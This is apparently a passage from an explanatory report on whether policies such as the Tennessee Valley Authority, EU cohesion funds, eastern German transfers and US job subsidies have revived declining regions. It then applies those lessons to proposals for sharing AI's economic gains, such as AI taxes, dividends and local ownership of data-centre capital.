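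Alliances could help countries that have little to offer alone. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could ask for more by negotiating together than separately, though each would be tempted to make its own deal first. Military ties also help. The Philippines lets American forces use nine of its bases, which may give its government more influence in Washington than its call centres do.

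Governments may sometimes overlook their own strengths in the AI supply chain. Liu and Turobov compared 117 policy documents with countries' actual positions in the chain and found that the policies tend to mention finished products such as language models but omit materials, packaging and networking hardware. A country could therefore spend heavily on a second-rate national chatbot while neglecting a factory that the whole industry needs.

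### Whether poorer countries fall behind or catch up

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in January 2024 that AI would affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 per cent in emerging economies and 26 per cent in low-income countries. Poor countries therefore have fewer jobs at risk, but also fewer jobs that AI could make more productive. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an IMF working paper by Cerutti and colleagues, estimated that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Better preparation and access would narrow this gap but probably not close it. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) similarly warned in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that AI could reverse a decades-long trend of poorer countries catching up.

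These forecasts depend on how quickly poor countries adopt AI. Adoption could be fast because the technology is getting cheaper. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The finding that inexperienced workers gain most from AI assistance is also encouraging for countries that are short of specialists. A nurse in a rural clinic might gain more from AI than a specialist in a teaching hospital, who already knows most of what it would suggest.

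The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing countries adapt cheap, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs and leave frontier models to others. It also lists obstacles, including unreliable electricity, poor connectivity, scarce data and weak management. Malawi, for example, would need to spend money on these problems even if every model were free.

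Small AI could still help countries own AI as well as use it. If a Malawian company adapted an open-weight model to give farmers advice in Chichewa and ran it on its own computers, most of the income would stay in Malawi, and no foreign government could switch it off. But the company would have to import its chips, and it would have little to sell to countries with better AI.

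## Whether public policy has revived declining regions

A region's decline adds to lasting human disempowerment only if nobody can reverse it. Governments have tried to revive declining regions with dams, grants, retraining and tax breaks, and some poor regions have become much richer. But a policy can restore income and work without restoring residents' political leverage. To have that leverage, residents must produce something other people need or hold a claim on income that a government can't easily withdraw.

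Distressed places often stay distressed. Bartik (2025), in *Federal and state governments can help solve the employment problems of people*, calls a labour market distressed if unusually few residents aged 25 to 54 have jobs. About 47 per cent of Americans lived in such places in 2000, roughly three-quarters of them in places that were still distressed in 2014–2018. But New York's employment rate rose from 6.9 points below the national average to slightly above it over the same period. Because some places recover without help, a policy deserves credit only if the places it helped did better than similar places that it didn't help.

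### Dams and factories in the Tennessee Valley

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to modernise one of the poorest parts of the United States. It built dams, roads and a 650-mile canal, and sold cheap electricity to attract factories to a farming region of 163 counties. Between 1934 and 2000 it received about $20 billion in federal money (at 2000 prices). In the early 1950s the subsidy was worth about a tenth of the average household's income. Congress made the power system pay for itself from 1959, so economists can see what happened after the subsidies stopped.

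*Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013) compares the Tennessee Valley with the rest of the South, the rest of the country, and six regions where Congress considered but never approved authorities like the Tennessee Valley Authority. The comparisons adjust for conditions in each county before the programme. From 1940 to 1960, both farm and factory employment grew about 10 to 12 percentage points a decade faster in the valley. After 1960 the farm gains disappeared, but factory employment still grew about 3 points a decade faster. By 2000, the faster growth had compounded to roughly 40 per cent more factory jobs than the valley would otherwise have had.

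Factories may have kept growing because firms near one another share suppliers, skilled workers and ideas. But if a factory worker moves to Tennessee, some other place loses the same benefits. In Kline and Moretti's model, moving a worker from county $i$ to county $j$ raises national output only if

$$\frac{Y_i}{L_i}(\lambda+\sigma_i)<\frac{Y_j}{L_j}(\lambda+\sigma_j)$$

Here $Y/L$ is output per worker, $\lambda$ is labour's share of output, and $\sigma$ is the percentage rise in productivity when the density of factory workers rises by 1 per cent. Suppose output per worker is $100,000 in both counties, $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\sigma$ is 0.2. The move then raises output by $80,000 in the receiving county and lowers it by the same amount in the other. If $\sigma$ were 0.3 in the receiving county, the country would gain $10,000.

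Kline and Moretti found no sign that productivity responded more strongly to the clustering of factories in some places than in others, so they conclude that losses elsewhere cancelled the Tennessee Valley's gains from clustering. The Tennessee Valley Authority's long-run benefits of $23.8 billion still exceeded its costs of $17.3 billion, because its dams and roads directly made factories more productive.

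This is strong evidence that a government can build up a poor region, but weaker evidence that it can revive a declining one. The Tennessee Valley lacked electricity and roads in 1933, whereas Youngstown already had both when its mills closed. The data also stop in 2000, just before the worst years of the China shock.

The valley has electricity that AI companies now need. Selling it to data centers increased TVA's net income by $220 million (DiGangi, 2026, *Data center power sales drive $220M increase in TVA’s net income*), and in November TVA agreed to a $1.7 billion data center deal (DiGangi, 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*). TVA has put large customers in a separate price class and avoided raising household rates, according to *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price* (Myers, 2026). But residents don't control TVA, and Washington has kept most of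 the bargaining power that comes with the electricity. The president nominates TVA's directors, and in 2025 President Trump dismissed three of them, leaving the board without enough members to make major decisions.

### Europe's regional funds

The European Union (EU) spends far more on poorer regions than the United States does. Its cohesion policy helps pay for roads, broadband, training and business support, mostly through programmes that national and regional authorities run. The budget for 2021–2027 is €378 billion, according to the European Commission's *Tenth Report on Economic, Social and Territorial Cohesion*. That is about €120 a year for each EU resident, and much more in poorer regions.

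The Commission's evaluation of two of the main funds for 2014–2020 estimates that they raised the EU's GDP by 0.6 per cent and the GDP of its less developed regions by 3.4 per cent. Ceccanti (2025) adds in *ERDF and CF 2014-2020 ex post evaluation* that the funds narrowed the gap in GDP per person between the richest and poorest fifths of regions by 3.5 per cent. A gap of €30,000, for example, would shrink by about €1,000.

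These estimates come from an economic model that assumes certain ways that public investment raises output. Other statistical methods in the evaluation also found gains, but Daminger, Huber and Nowotny (2026), in *Counterfactual Impact Evaluation of Cohesion Policy 2014-2020*, could not confirm that the funds caused them. They tried to compare regions just below the income limits for extra funding with regions just above them. This comparison works only if funding changes sharply at the limits, and they found no clear change, perhaps because the EU had added a middle category of regions. Their result is therefore not evidence that the funds had no effect.

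The long-run record is mixed too. Regional GDP per person in the countries that have joined since 2004 has risen from 52 to 80 per cent of the EU average, according to the European Commission's *On the Tenth Report on economic, social and territorial cohesion* (2026). Foreign investment and access to the single market also contributed. But the number of regions below 75 per cent of the average rose from 78 to 86 in less than a decade, and five of the regions newly below that level are in France. The policy has coincided with fast growth in places that started poor, while places in richer countries have fallen behind. Results also depend on how well local officials can plan and manage projects, and many remote rural areas lack this capacity, according to Rural Pact's *EU Regional and Cohesion Funds evaluation confirms strong overall performance*.

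Poor regions in Europe have a better claim on this money than American counties have on federal grants. The EU's treaties commit it to reducing regional disparities, and changing them requires every member state to agree. But the treaties do not set an amount, so governments negotiate a new budget every seven years. They can also change what the money is for. By the end of 2025, 25 countries had moved €34.6 billion, equal to about 9 per cent of the current budget, to new priorities including defence and energy.

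Regional leaders fear they will lose more control under the Commission's proposal to combine each country's funds in a single plan after 2027. The European Committee of the Regions' *The state of regions and cities* (2026) warns that this centralised design would limit regions' involvement. The committee can advise on the budget but has no vote on it.

### Eastern Germany after 1990

Eastern Germany received more help than almost any other declining region. When East and West Germany merged their currencies in July 1990, they converted eastern wages into West German marks at a rate of one to one. Few eastern factories could afford to pay those wages, and many soon lost their customers in the Soviet bloc. A government agency, the Treuhandanstalt, took over thousands of state firms that employed about four million people. It then sold or closed the firms, and most of those jobs disappeared.

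The federal government and western states paid for new roads, railways and phone lines, but more than half of the money went to pensions, unemployment benefits and other social spending. Most estimates put the net transfer over the first 25 years between €1.5 trillion and €2 trillion. That is about €4,000 to €5,000 a year for each eastern resident, more than ten times what the TVA received per resident at its peak, adjusted for inflation.

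By the first standard, the policy largely worked in eastern Germany. Output per person rose from less than half of the western level in 1991 to roughly three-quarters of it, and unemployment fell from nearly 20 per cent in 2005 to well under 10. Yet the east lost more than a million people, many of them young, through net migration to the west. It is also hard to know how much of the recovery the transfers caused, since no similar region went through reunification without them.

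Political discontent has stayed high in eastern Germany. In the federal election of February 2025, the far-right Alternative for Germany won about a third of the vote in the east and less than a fifth in the west. Immigration and distrust of the established parties probably explain part of this gap. Easterners may also be discontented because their incomes rose without their gaining much ownership or authority. By a common estimate, they bought about 5 per cent of the assets sold by the Treuhandanstalt, the privatisation agency, while western Germans bought most of the rest. The median eastern household has about a third of the wealth of the median western one, and easterners hold about 12 per cent of the country's top positions although they are about a fifth of the population.

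Despite their discontent, easterners still have political power. The five eastern states have 19 of the 69 votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents state governments, with only about 15 per cent of the country's people. Easterners' pensions are also fairly secure. They have followed the same rules as western ones since 2023, so a government could not cut them without cutting pensions everywhere. By contrast, a special €156 billion programme for the eastern states ended on schedule in 2019.

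Dresden has regained a different kind of leverage, because carmakers in western Germany need the chips its workers make. The city inherited skilled workers from East Germany's electronics industry, and with heavy subsidies it has become one of Europe's main centres of chipmaking. Magdeburg hoped for the same from a planned Intel factory, but Intel cancelled it in 2025 despite a promise of nearly €10 billion in public money.

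### Retraining workers who lost jobs to imports

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a small federal programme, paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits for Americans who lost work to imports. Its two best-known evaluations reached opposite conclusions.

A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica compared participants in the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme with similar people claiming ordinary unemployment benefits. Four years after losing their jobs, participants were still earning less than the comparison group, and the programme's cost to society exceeded its benefits by about $54,000 per participant. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compared similar workers who got different decisions on their applications because they happened to be assigned to stricter or more lenient government investigators. Approved workers gave up about $10,000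 in income while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than workers whose applications failed.

Hyman's comparison is more convincing, because people who choose to retrain may have worse prospects in ways that matching can't account for. Four years is also a short time to judge a course that can take two years. But even in Hyman's study, the yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year.

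Retraining gives workers bargaining power only while employers are short of their new skill. A machinist laid off in 2005 could retrain as a bookkeeper and expect years of work, but a bookkeeper retraining today has to guess which jobs AI won't replace. Retraining may also do little for the places where workers live, since Hyman found that participants from the hardest-hit regions became more likely to move away. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme Hyman studied, was easy to withdraw, and its authority to accept new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022 when Congress failed to renew it.

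### Paying firms to create jobs

American states and cities spend more than $70 billion a year on tax breaks and cash grants for firms that promise jobs. Most of that money pays for jobs that would have existed anyway. Bartik estimates from a review of earlier research that between 2 and 25 per cent of subsidised jobs exist because of the subsidy.

Suppose a state pays $20,000 for each of 1,000 jobs in a distressed area, but 900 of them would have been created anyway. The state has spent $20 million to create 100 jobs, or $200,000 each. If each of these jobs supports another half a job in local shops and services, the total rises to 150 jobs. In severely distressed areas, about half of new jobs go to people who move in, so 75 more existing residents have work, at a cost of about $267,000 each.

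*Using Place-Based Jobs Policies to Help Distressed Communities* (Bartik, 2020) recommends training workers for particular employers, advising small manufacturers and building infrastructure. These cost less than half as much per job as tax breaks. Grand Rapids, Michigan, used such services alongside tax breaks and has gained more than 10 per cent in factory jobs since 1990, while the country lost a quarter. That is only one city, but the services also help places keep their leverage over employers, because a firm that gets a tax break can ask for another by threatening to leave, whereas a new road or a trained workforce stays behind if the firm goes.

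Bartik estimates that substantially raising employment in the most distressed places would cost around $100,000 per job and $20 billion a year in total for at least ten years. The benefits could be much larger, since twenty years of earnings at $60,000 a year are worth about $919,000 today. But Congress has shown little interest in paying. The Recompete programme, which drew partly on Bartik's research, was first proposed at more than $17 billion a year for ten years. Congress authorised $1 billion and provided $200 million, about 0.1 per cent of the original proposal.

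### Whether aid should follow people

Many economists think governments should help poor people directly and let places decline. Route Fifty (2019) describes the usual view that people gain most from help moving somewhere with better opportunities. Aid to a place also benefits its landlords and well-paid residents, and it does not reach poor people in rich cities. Kline and Moretti quote the economists Edward Glaeser and Joshua Gottlieb, who concluded in 2008 that "any government spatial policy is as likely to reduce as to increase welfare".

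The main reply is that many people don't move. More than half of Americans spend most of their careers in the labour market where they grew up. Bartik reports that even large local job losses raise departures by less than a percentage point over the following decade, and that the financial and emotional cost of moving often exceeds a year's income. Moving also doesn't help those who stay. When a place loses population, it loses jobs in about the same proportion, because the people who leave were also customers and sometimes employers. Bartik (2020) therefore argues that encouraging people to leave destroys jobs in distressed areas.

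This reply supports creating jobs in places where many residents lack work. It doesn't justify subsidies in booming areas, where newcomers take nearly all the new jobs and property owners gain the most. The case for moving people also weakens if AI eliminates similar office jobs in every city.

Aid to people may still be more politically secure than aid to places. Americans everywhere receive Social Security, so members of Congress from every district have reason to defend it, while few had reason to defend the Recompete grants for distressed areas. Bartik suggests broadening support for job-creation money by giving some to every place and more to distressed ones. But pensions and benefits still leave residents with little they could withhold as leverage.

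### Proposals for AI

Proposals for sharing the gains from AI repeat many of these choices. The table compares what each proposal would give residents of a declining region and who could take it away.

| Proposal | What residents would get | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Regional AI research and training | Skilled jobs and perhaps new firms | Congress, in any annual budget |
| Cash payments to everyone | Income wherever they live | Congress, though cuts would anger voters everywhere |
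| A national tax on AI use | Public services or payments, if Congress shares the revenue | Congress, by changing how it shares the money |
| A national fund that owns AI shares | Dividends | Whoever controls payouts |
| Local ownership of AI capital | Income and some control | Local owners, by selling; higher governments, by taxing it |

Spreading AI development to more regions comes closest to restoring the leverage they had through work. In 2023 Muro and colleagues proposed more research at universities outside the main technology cities and a shared computing resource that would cost about $2.6 billion over six years. Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development* describes grants the Biden administration made for this purpose, including $65 million to bring AI into Georgia's factories and $63 million for AI and robotics training in south-western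 Pennsylvania. Developing an AI system that suits local steelmakers or farmers might give a region a product that others want to buy.

Some economists reply that AI firms work best in clusters. Kline and Moretti found that moving factory jobs between regions neither raised nor lowered national output through clustering, which gives no national reason to concentrate those jobs or to spread them out, though AI research may behave differently. The larger problem is that the national network of AI research institutes that Muro and colleagues wanted to expand costs about $100 million a year, one two-hundredth of what Bartik thinks distressed places need. The jobs it creates would also restore regions' leverage only while AI development needs people.

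Cash payments are simpler, and Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982 from a public fund built on oil revenue. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor halved the payment to about $1,000 to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled the cut legal. Alaskans were angry, and politicians have argued over the amount ever since. Even a popular, universal dividend that has lasted for decades can therefore be cut when the government wants the money.

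Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on AI use and urge governments to pass it before they depend on AI revenue, while they still have reason to heed their citizens. Cloud companies would measure the use and report the tax, so officials wouldn't have to trust the AI developers' figures. People who run AI on their own computers would be harder to tax. Acting early makes sense, but a later government could still keep the tax and spend the money on something else.

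Ownership gives people a stronger legal claim than a grant does, but it takes a lot of capital. At a 4 per cent return, the imaginary town that lost its claims office would need $1.5 billion of assets, or $75,000 per resident, to replace the $60 million a year it lost in wages. Replacing only the $3 million a year it lost in tax would take $75 million, or $3,750 per resident. A town could plausibly build up the smaller sum by demanding a share of a data centre in return for permission to build it.

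A national fund could buy far more, but the town would then depend on the national government to pay out the profits. If the town owned its share directly, it would receive the income without relying on anyone's goodwill, and might get a say in how the data centre operates. But most of the town's savings would then be in one building, whose computers soon go out of date, and a council short of money might sell the stake to pay for a few years of schools.
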